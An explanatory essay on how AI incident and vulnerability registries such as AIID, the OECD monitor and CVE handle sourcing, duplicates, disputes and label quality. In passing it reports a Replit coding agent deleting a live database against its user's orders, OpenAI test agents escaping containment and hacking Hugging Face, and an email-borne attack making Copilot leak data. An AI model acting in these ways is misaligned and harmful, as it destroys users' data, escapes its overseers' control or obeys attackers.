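# Governing shared AI incident and vulnerability registries: provenance, duplicates, disputes and quality

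## What AI incident and vulnerability registries record

An AI incident registry is a maintained public list of events in which an AI system reportedly contributed to harm. A vulnerability registry lists weaknesses in products, mostly software, that an attacker could exploit. Each entry in either kind of registry has a stable identifier, so that different people can be sure they mean the same event or flaw. Public lists of software vulnerabilities go back to the 1990s. Broad registries of AI incidents appeared around 2020, and their founders took computer security and aviation as models.

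Volunteers, paid editors, companies, security researchers and software that scans the news all add to these registries. With so many contributors, a registry needs rules on who may add to it, how to record where a statement came from, when to merge two reports into one entry, whose version stands in a dispute, and how good an entry must be before anyone relies on it. Governing a registry means making and enforcing those rules.

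### From a crash to an entry

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, the same day. According to its notice *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. CNBC's *A Waymo hit a child near an elementary school* (2026) drew on that notice and a Waymo blog post.

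The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a US nonprofit, stores the text of the CNBC story as a source report (a document that supports an entry), numbered 6833. The entry, *Incident 1361* (2026), is the database's own four-sentence account of the crash, based on the CNBC story and an Al Jazeera article.

To turn the story into an entry, an editor had to decide whether the crash belonged in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) bases inclusion partly on whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and a child who runs out from behind a double-parked SUV is in danger from any driver. The editor also had to separate the crash from the other events in the article. CNBC also described a Waymo car that hit several parked cars in Los Angeles two days later, with a human specialist driving,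 and at least 19 occasions on which Waymo vehicles had passed school buses in Austin, Texas. The Los Angeles crash is hard to call an AI incident if a person was driving. The Austin cases may well qualify, but as separate events.

The AIID entry says the car "reportedly" struck the child, who "allegedly" sustained minor injuries. This hedging is policy, because Atherton and McGregor want the database to record public allegations without ruling on each one. The entry also carries machine-assigned risk labels, one of which classifies the crash under "Lack of capability or robustness". That label implies an answer to a question NHTSA had only just begun to investigate. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the use of language models rather than people to label AIID's entries to the volume of reports.

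An entry can also lack later findings. On 3 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, released preliminary findings. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) put the crash at about 8:30 a.m. and gave the child's age as nine. In early December the AIID entry still listed only the two news stories from January.

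### The basic terms

A record is one entry in a registry and represents one event, one vulnerability or, in a library catalogue, one published work. A source report is a document that supports a record, such as a news article, court filing, security advisory or company disclosure. One record may have many source reports. Most of the difficulty in running a registry comes from turning source reports into records, because someone has to judge what a set of documents, each with its own author and date, shows as a whole.

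An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or near harm, but registries set its boundaries differently. AIID counts near harm, such as when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker nearby cuts the power. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own monitor, reserves the word for events that led to actual harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split in legislation. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, while California's law on frontier models also covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. The paper lists as unsolved the questions of when a single incident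 begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

A hazard, which AIID calls an issue, is a danger or weakness that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. The OECD monitor classified an article on how AI could be used for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks as a hazard because the article reported no actual harm. The case of the robot that a worker stopped in time would probably be a hazard there too, though AIID classifies it as an incident.

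A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. If another Waymo car hit another child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle, an AIID editor could file that crash as a variant of Incident 1361. A third newspaper article about the Santa Monica crash would just be another source report.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to break its security. Vulnerabilities are one kind of hazard. Many other hazards, such as a chatbot's tendency to give bad medical advice, endanger people without giving an attacker a way in.

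Incidents and vulnerabilities need different evidence, as two cases at the start of *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) show. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. Establishing the Replit case requires evidence that the agent deleted a particular database on a particular day. For the Copilot case, it is enough to show that the attack works on the product, and if a second laboratory can repeat it, there need not be a victim. The paper on the Copilot attack called it a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues entered it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

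The share of records that involve actual harm depends heavily on where the records came from. Of the 285 records in their catalogue that came from researchers' demonstrations or from disclosures of weaknesses to vendors, 5 involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 that came from attacks in the wild or from failures without an attacker. The overall share, 38%, therefore reflects the mix of sources more than the danger of the technology.

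### The main registries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Anyone may submit a source report, and editors decide what to do with it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By mid-November, the incident numbers on its home page had reached 1828, but this is only a rough guide to the database's size because editors retire a number when they merge two records. The numbers are an even less reliable guide to trends, since Atherton (2026) explained that some of the 148 added between May and July came from working through older reporting, including a concentrated batch from Kosovo.

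The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to group news articles into events and a language model to classify them, so it needs no submissions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. In early October, the OECD listing showed about 18,100 incidents and hazards combined, with a notice that the contents do not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries.

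AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. Its editors compile it by hand from public sources and accept submissions. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes automated systems that many people would not call AI.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) belongs to another nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. It records how models, datasets and whole systems fail. "Vulnerability" here has a broader sense than the one above, because it covers bias and poor performance as well as security holes.

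MITRE, the US nonprofit that created the CVE list described below, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in 2024. Companies submit accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the accounts with other members. It is a registry only in a loose sense, because the public cannot browse or count the entries.

The Replit and Copilot cases come from the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

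Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the worldwide list of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign its identifiers, each within a stated scope. The list holds more than 300,000 records. Like other software, AI products appear in it when they have a security flaw, and the Copilot weakness is listed as CVE-2025-32711. The list does not cover cases where a chatbot harms a user without any breach of security.

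### How records go wrong

Some records have gaps in their provenance, meaning the recorded source of each statement, who entered it and who changed it. Mengesha and colleagues report that 934 of the 5,866 submissions AIID had received by spring 2026 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Nobody can tell whether these contributors had a stake in the matter or how many submissions each one sent, though the articles they submitted may be sound.

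Duplicates are easier to see. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AIM has at least four records of the break-in:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), of 21 July
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), of 25 July
- OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), of 26 July
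- OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), of 28 July

The record of 25 July dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the record of 26 July dates it to 22 July. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single record, *Incident 1604* (2026), with twelve source reports and an incident date of 11 July that the editor marked as inferred.

Deduplication means finding records or reports that describe the same thing and joining them. It can go wrong through missed duplicates, which leave two records for one thing, and false merges, which join two things in one record. The right choice is not always obvious. In the case of the break-in, a second victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, was added in the record of 28 July. AIID's editor put the news story about that victim under the existing record, but somebody counting victims could reasonably want two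 records. Missed duplicates can also greatly inflate a total. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches. Three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and the general articles that described no particular event.

Better sourcing may not resolve disputes over the facts of an incident. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched the child in Santa Monica, and that by Waymo's own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local news site Santa Monica Next, points out that the limit in school zones is 15, so the car had probably been speeding. Both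 statements can be true, and a record needs both to cover the dispute without favoring one side.

Finally, a record can be thin or wrong. The summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunctions Cause Traffic Disruptions and Emergency Response Interventions* (2026) describes robotaxis that got stuck during emergencies in California and blocked intersections in Nashville. AIM classed this as an incident, but the machine-written justification rests largely on a child being struck, which the summary never mentions. The record combines several events, so a reader would have to go back to the articles to check the classification. Many vulnerability records are nearly bare at publication and depend on enrichment, the later addition of severity, product or category data. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has traditionally added this data to CVE records.

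### Why CVE and WorldCat are worth comparing

AI registries are too young to have tested many of their own rules. CVE dates from 1999, and WorldCat, the catalogue that libraries build together through their cooperative OCLC, dates from 1971. Both have had many contributors who answer to different employers, and both have long experience with duplicates, disputes over content, poor records and uncertain funding.

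The comparison is limited because incidents are harder to check directly. Two librarians who disagree about an edition can compare title pages, and a security engineer can often reproduce a software flaw by installing the affected version and trying the attack. An incident happened once, and almost everyone who writes about it knows it only through reports, many of them from parties with a reputation or a lawsuit to protect. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with US aviation, where the law requires accident reports. AI had no such requirement when the database began, so its collection represents "public incidents", the ones that the popular or research press covered. The EU and California now require some reports, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither obliges the authorities to publish them, so the newer laws have not changed this much.

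The contrast is one of degree. The Santa Monica crash is unusually well documented because NHTSA requires crash reports from companies that operate automated cars. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers published a technical reconstruction of it. But a flaw in an AI service may become impossible to reproduce once the company updates the model. Still, experience with books and software flaws is most useful for questions of organisation, such as how contributors respond to a rule or what happens when money runs short. It is less useful for deciding whether two reports describe the same event, or what happened in it.

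There are four competing views on how to run a shared registry. The first is that a single editorial team should judge every submission and write every record, roughly as AIID does. The second is that software should collect and classify reports as fast as the news appears, as AIM does. The third is that many organisations should each have authority over their own area under common rules, as in CVE. The fourth is that the institutions that use the records should also write them and share the cost, as in the members' cooperative behind WorldCat. These views differ on five questions: who may contribute and how the registry records the origin of each statement; when two reports describe the same thing; who settles disagreements; how complete and accurate a record must be; and who owns and pays for the registry.

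## The case for one editorial team

Supporters of a single editorial team believe that a few trained people who decide every case will be fairer and more consistent than a crowd of contributors or a program. The main example is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor, described the database's 6,173 source reports as "6,173 debates" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a May 2026 talk at the US standards agency NIST.

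*Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes the questions that are open to debate. Khoa Lam, then the senior editor, found it hardest to decide whether something was an incident at all, because real events do not always fit the definition. Daniel Atherton, now the lead editor, struggled to establish the order of events, who had deployed the system and whom it had harmed, since an article may describe one victim and only allude to others. Kate Perkins spent much of her time looking for the date of the first harm and the name of the developer. Janet Schwartz often received a story that was part of a larger one and had to find the rest.

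The article that a contributor sends in lacks much of this information, so somebody has to look for it. AIID's editors may use AI tools for that research, so the main reason to have human editors is to decide afterwards whether the event belongs in the database and what a public record should say about a named company or person when the facts are in dispute.

### How the database came to rely on editors

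McGregor began the work in late 2018 with a spreadsheet. According to the AI Incident Database, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled most of the first collection. Yoon started from links that two researchers had gathered, used them to choose search terms, and read the relevant results on the first three pages of Google. The database opened to the public in November 2020.

McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), deliberately left incidents untitled. Descriptions change as people learn more, and he expected the participating companies and nonprofits to have difficulty agreeing on titles. Editors now write a title for every incident, so one team makes the decision and the participants don't have to agree.

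The editors of the AI Incident Database have developed their rules in response to the cases they receive. By 2022 the review queue had filled with submissions about dangers that had not yet harmed anyone, so Lam (2022), with McGregor and Kevin Paeth, proposed the separate category of "issue", along with the category of variant. The database calls its criteria "adaptive", meaning that editors keep extending the rules they use to accept or reject submissions.

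### From submission to record

The current rules are in Version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026. An editor first enters the submission as a source report, copying its title, author, dates and full text verbatim. In a second pass, the editor creates or updates the incident that the source supports, with a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system. Because the source report and the incident entry stay separate, a reader who doubts the editor's account can compare it with the source.

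Before creating an incident, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone could trace?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a motion, the draft cites a court decision that does not exist, and a colleague notices before anyone files it. This is a specific event, an AI system produced the draft, and the false citation would not be there without it, but the case fails on the fourth question. Atherton and McGregor treat a private draft that someone catches before use as a product error or, at most, an issue.

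That result is not obvious, because a near miss counts when something independent of the system prevented the harm, and the colleague is independent of the chatbot. By the same rule, it counts as an incident when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot. A plausible difference is that the robot had already put a person in danger, while the draft had not reached a court or a client. Under the guide, errors that stay inside private drafting are presumed not to count, though editors may depart from this presumption if they have a good reason. The case would probably fail the fifth question anyway, because law firms seldom publish their discarded drafts.

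If the colleague misses the error and the lawyer files the motion, the event becomes an incident, even if the lawyer later corrects the filing. The editor dates the incident to the filing and may name a chatbot developer only if a source does. The fourth question applies to outages in the same way. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down show only that the outage was widespread, but an outage that interrupts emergency care would qualify as an incident.

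Once an event is in, the editors match the wording to what the sources establish, without ruling on who is right:

| What the sources establish | How the editor words it |
|---|---|
| An accusation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | States the event plainly and stays cautious about disputed causes and harm |
| A court or regulator has formally found a violation | States the finding plainly and names the body where useful |
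| A settlement without an admission | Still calls the wrongdoing alleged |
| A dispute over whether a video or image is AI-generated | Attributes the judgement to whoever made it |

Even a tiny team can apply such rules unevenly. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed two incidents in which police officers had misused a license-plate reader to track women. The title about an officer in Costa Mesa, California, included the word "reportedly", although the text below it was a prosecutor's announcement that he had pleaded guilty. The title about a lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, had no hedge, and the text below it was a news story about his arrest. There may be good reasons for both choices. The opening of the announcement mentions police databases without naming the license-plate system, and the Kechi record may have other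 sources. Still, the hedge appears to belong on the title about the arrest rather than the one about the guilty plea.

The guide also requires editors who use AI tools to open the source behind every citation, quotation, date and link that a tool produces. They must check that the source calls the material AI-generated, since a suspicion or an unreliable detector is not enough. They must search the database under likely alternative names before concluding that an event is new, and reread the finished title and description against the main source. Atherton and McGregor used generative AI to research and draft the guide, and state that they reviewed the text and are responsible for it.

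They also list five biases to which their own editors are prone, each with a remedy:

- **Automation bias** is trusting a generated summary or suggestion unchecked, and the remedy is to open the source.
- **Confirmation bias** is accepting a weak allegation because it fits what the editor already thinks of a company or country. The editor should look for contrary reporting.
- **Cultural bias** is judging privacy or dignity everywhere by one country's standards, which local reporting can help to correct.
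- **Availability bias** is favoring English-language, well-publicized or easily searchable events. Editors should search local outlets, regulators' notices and other languages when they can.
- **Hindsight bias** is treating a later verdict or recall as if everyone could have foreseen it, so the record should preserve what people knew at each stage.

All five remedies depend on the editor's own discipline. The twelve-item final publishing checklist does not include approval by a second editor.

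### What the editors found hard

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024; published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies those that were hard to handle under the editing rules. It also examines two taxonomies, sets of labels that annotators add to incidents after the editors have finished. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 incidents and the other to 188.

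The paper identifies four kinds of difficulty. The first is time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued for years as families fell into debt and children were taken into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

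The second difficulty is repetition, since a chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in much the same way. AIID handles these repeated failures as variants. The third is harm to society as a whole. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election, though it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed. In 2024 the editors chose to include such cases. The 2026 guide classifies a source that reports only a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, as an issue rather than an incident, so Incident 348 might not be included today. When the rules change, older records may no longer meet them, which makes it harder to compare one year with another.

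The fourth difficulty is missing knowledge. A company may hold facts that editors cannot see, and some facts are unavailable to everyone because the logs are gone. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, either. The paper concluded that mandatory reporting would still leave gaps.

Their remedies are mostly ways of recording doubt. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures labels mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the supporting passage and their reasons, so that others can revise the label later. For the CSET labels, better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not end it, partly because the annotators had different backgrounds.

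This last finding weakens the claim that trained people judge alike, and is the closest the study comes to testing it. The study's authors include the people who run the database, they chose the hard cases by their own judgement, and they gave no figure for how often two editors disagree. The study is good evidence that the problems are real and need thought, but it does not show that one small team handles them better than some other arrangement would.

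### What it costs

The team has become very small. The 2023 account profiled four editors. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *About* page named two, Atherton and McGregor, and McGregor is also the executive director. The page credited Atherton with 902 new incidents and 3,336 source reports, roughly half of everything in the database. The next named person, Lam, had 93 incidents and 417 reports. At the end of his NIST talk, McGregor thanked the editing team and listed one name. So the person who finds a story often also decides whether it counts and how to describe it.

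Hand editing also limits how many incidents a registry can cover. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from the hand-compiled AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's automatic monitor. Duplicates inflate the OECD figure, but the gap is still large. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, described manually linking new reports to existing incidents as a bottleneck and a source of inconsistent judgement. They proposed software that ranks likely matches for the editor to choose from, which would save time without replacing the team.

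The queue is harder to quantify. The *About* page mentions large collections from two universities that are still waiting for entry. The Kechi story dates from October 2022 and reached the database in September 2026. Atherton's roundups of new incidents on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* were monthly in spring 2024 and now cover three months at a time, though that may be a matter of preference. These examples don't show how long an ordinary submission waits.

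*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay, averaging 170 days, for incidents with autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Both figures include the time journalists took to publish, so the editors are not responsible for all of the delay.

The same researchers, McGregor among them, ran the most demanding test of the database so far. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report their collisions, which gives an independent count. Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). The researchers then used each series to sort the months into phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7%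 expected by chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIID, because some collisions are not AI incidents, such as when a driver rear-ends a parked test car. Even so, anyone who used AIID's monthly counts to track autonomous vehicle safety would have learned almost nothing. Careful editing cannot fix this, because editors can only judge the events that reach them.

Mengesha and colleagues write that a harm reaches a public database only if someone notices it, recognizes AI as the cause and reports it where the database will pick it up. In their example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people from certain postcodes. No one can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the case would probably never reach the database. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers that the database probably gives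 too much weight to rich countries, well-known companies, dramatic events and the English-language press.

Other registries share this bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and found that all three rely mostly on English-language sources. An editor can at least deliberately search in places the press neglects, and AIID's September entries included a knife attack in Zürich, sourced from a German-language newspaper. It is unclear how much of this a team of two can do.

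The editors mainly reply to these criticisms that the database is a map of documented events and public claims, and that nobody should treat it as a census. Abraham and colleagues add that experts can learn things from the records that the counts don't show. By reading AIID's reports on autonomous vehicles, they identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's exit. This is a reasonable defense of detailed, well-sourced records, but a weak test of what experts can learn from them, because the researchers already had the state's figures. A panel that had never seen those figures would be a fairer test.

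Readers do not always respect the distinction. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that fraud using deepfakes was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. McGregor later cited the coverage as an achievement in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), but Abraham and colleagues took it as a warning about how much influence an informal post can have. On a larger team, a colleague might have questioned the phrase before it was published.

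The editors have two answers to their dependence on so few people. The first is recruitment. In 2023, half of the active editors had earned their places by submitting many good incidents, and the guide now gives newcomers written rules to learn from. The team has still shrunk, and the database runs on what McGregor called a tight budget in *Funding the AIID* (2026). The second answer is that AIID was never supposed to do the work alone. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would keep their own incident databases and share the data, but eight years on he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. He blames the law above all, because a company's record of harm caused by its product may be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

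## The case for automatic collection

A story reaches the AI Incident Database (AIID) only if somebody notices it, sends it in and waits for one of two editors. Supporters of automatic collection want software to scan the news every day, group the articles into events and label each event. The main example is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which the OECD develops with its expert group on AI incidents. By early December 2026 it had about 19,660 entries and had been growing by roughly 25 a day since early October.

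Automatic collection is faster than manual collection and can handle more records. Software can also go back over old records when the rules change, which a small editorial team rarely has time to do. After the OECD replaced AIM's method in November 2024, it began to relabel older entries using the new method.

Automatic collection also provides a denominator for calculating what share of AI news concerns harm. AIID lacks one because it stores only the articles its editors accept. AIM's developers can calculate the share because their software also processes the rest of the AI news. At the AAAI conference in January 2026, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events in the news stayed stable. Because the denominator counts news rather than use, a stable share does not show whether AI systems are becoming safer or more dangerous. OECD's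 *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and tracked which ones were gaining or losing coverage.

Automatic collection can also find incidents in more countries. Eight of AIM's twenty newest entries in early December concerned events in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam, Hungary or Brazil. In one, a scammer used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man in Miaoli, Taiwan, for funeral money, and bank staff and police stopped the payment. English-speaking volunteers are unlikely to come across that story. The AI Incident Database (2026) has itself argued that non-English reporting matters because scams often exploit a locally familiar person or thing. But the study of incidents involving children discussed above found that AIM, too, relies mostly on English-language sources.

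### How the OECD monitor works

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as it stood in September 2025. The articles come from Event Registry, a commercial platform that processes more than 150,000 a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. AIM's software then takes five steps:

1. Once a day, it retrieves events from the previous one to four days that carry an AI-related tag, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
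2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, an event that started as an incident becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
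4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, its severity, the groups affected, the country and other fields. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini determines whether the new event belongs with any of them. Otherwise it becomes a new entry.

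About 1,000 AI-related events go through this process each day. The OECD puts the number that qualify at around 10 in one place and 30 in another, and the list's growth this autumn fits the higher figure better.

None of the five steps involves a person. The third comes closest to a check, because the articles can override the summary, but the same models process both. The OECD says it does not independently verify information from news outlets. It plans to add submissions from the public, court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources.

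The OECD chose the four-day window to catch the peak of news coverage, and warns that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event. The model writes the summary only once, when the entry is created. The US investigators' findings on the Santa Monica crash came more than five weeks after it happened, so AIM's software would probably have treated that news as a new entry or ignored it. AIID's rules at least allow its editors to add such findings later.

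### How accurate machine labels are

The OECD's description of the current method includes no accuracy figures, but its *Event Registry data* gives them for the method AIM used before November 2024. That software looked for sentences that named two things, such as a carmaker and its driving system, and estimated whether each sentence described an AI incident. Its developers tested it on 245 genuine incidents and 94 lookalikes that were not in its training data. It found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the sentences it flagged described genuine incidents.

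This would not carry over to a day's news. The figures imply that the software accepted about 27 of the 94 lookalikes. Incidents made up 72% of the test, but by the OECD's current figures only 1% to 3% of AI-related events are incidents, so a filter working on daily news has far more chances to raise a false alarm. However, the developers picked difficult lookalikes, and most news is easier to reject. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many of AIM's older entries were wrong.

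The software was worse at labelling than at detection. It scored 76 for severity, 67 for the groups harmed and 57 for the type of harm, on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed and mistaken labels lower the score. Anyone who sorted the older entries by type of harm would have encountered many errors.

Newer language models seem to do much better. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled incidents from AIID, AIM and the hand-compiled AIAAIC repository and had Claude Opus 5.5 label them. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller model separately labeled a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less well on which organization had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84), a question that AIID's human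 editors also find hard.

The researchers counted a label only if a word-for-word quotation from the source supported it. AIM publishes a machine-written paragraph of reasons for calling an event an incident or a hazard, and such a paragraph is much harder to check than a quotation.

Software can also label records that people have written. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign each of AIID's incidents a cause, a type of risk and a severity. Abraham and colleagues used labels of this kind for all 1,200 incidents in AIID in October 2025. With this approach, editors still judge what happened but don't have to classify it. Allmendinger and colleagues' result is encouraging for the tracker because they used the same MIT risk categories, but it doesn't test the tracker, which uses a different tool.

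Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high, because a person and a model can make the same guess from the same news story, as they might about the cause of the Santa Monica crash.

### What the filters let through

Deciding what counts as an event seems to be harder for AIM than labeling it. Mengesha and colleagues found that its filters also let through stories that combine many cases, articles that explain a pattern, and accounts of possible vulnerabilities.

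The twenty newest entries in early December show how this happens. AIM classified eight as incidents, but only three describe a particular event in which somebody used an AI system: the Taiwanese scam, a student in South Korea who reportedly cheated in exams, and a Vietnamese fabric seller accused of copying a designer's work with ChatGPT. The other five are an article on phishing in Hungary, an estimate of annual fraud losses in Brazil, new Chinese rules on insider trading, the European Commission's plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over earlier hacking incidents, and allegations that US officials obstructed inquiries into chip smuggling. The smuggling allegations involve AI hardware but no AI system that harmed anyone.

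Even the Taiwanese scam is in the wrong category by the OECD's own definition, which reserves "incident" for actual harm. The machine-written explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" but still calls the event an incident. Giving the software the same instructions for every article does not guarantee that it will apply them consistently.

The other twelve entries are hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6, Bill Gates's advice to Congress and an investor's warning about human extinction. Five are reactions to recent warnings that AI threatens the encryption now in use, and two of them report the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Another entry combines a Samsung robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots. So a single page of results contains a missed duplicate and what looks like a false merge. Including the warnings may be correct,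 because the OECD defines a hazard as anything that could plausibly lead to harm. But a count of hazards made this way largely measures how much people are talking about a danger.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter. It searched even more widely than AIM, starting with 674 million articles from a public news archive and adding Chinese-language news and trending topics from platforms such as Weibo. After a keyword search, a language model extracts the details of each remaining article. An article counts as a report of an event only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. Other articles about AI risk go into a separate collection of discussion. Gates's advice to Congress would probably end up there, but articles about real events may too if journalists report them vaguely.

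### Why the two databases count so differently

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, or about 30 a month. AIM's six-month average over roughly the same period was 326 a month, more than ten times as many, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to AIM's automated search in many languages and AIID's slower human review, which it considers more accurate.

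Some of the gap exists because AIM covers incidents that the other databases lack. Allmendinger and colleagues removed AIM entries that did not report actual harm, merged duplicates and set aside events that AIID or AIAAIC already had. For the period from January 2016 to early September 2026, this left 6,129 incidents found only in AIM, against 2,872 in the two hand-compiled databases together. Those 6,129 are about a third of the roughly 18,000 entries on AIM's list at the time. Language models did the removing and merging, and the agreement score of 0.92 covers only the labels, so the 6,129 figure is less certain than it looks.

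In some areas the advantage disappears. Mengesha and colleagues ran their search for chatbot self-harm cases on AIID as well as AIM, limited to the US:

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

The remaining AIID matches for 2025 were three safety tests and three composite stories, so human editors also let some of these through. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers first narrowed AIM's entries with its preset filters, which would have excluded a mislabeled case. Still, AIM had more than six times as many matches as AIID and half as many cases. One likely reason is that the suicides of American teenagers get a lot of English-language coverage, which volunteers notice and AIM's software splits into many entries. AIM's advantage probably lies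 in events like the Taiwanese scam. Deliberate misuse, including fraud and propaganda, accounts for 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled.

### Can an overcount be a lower bound?

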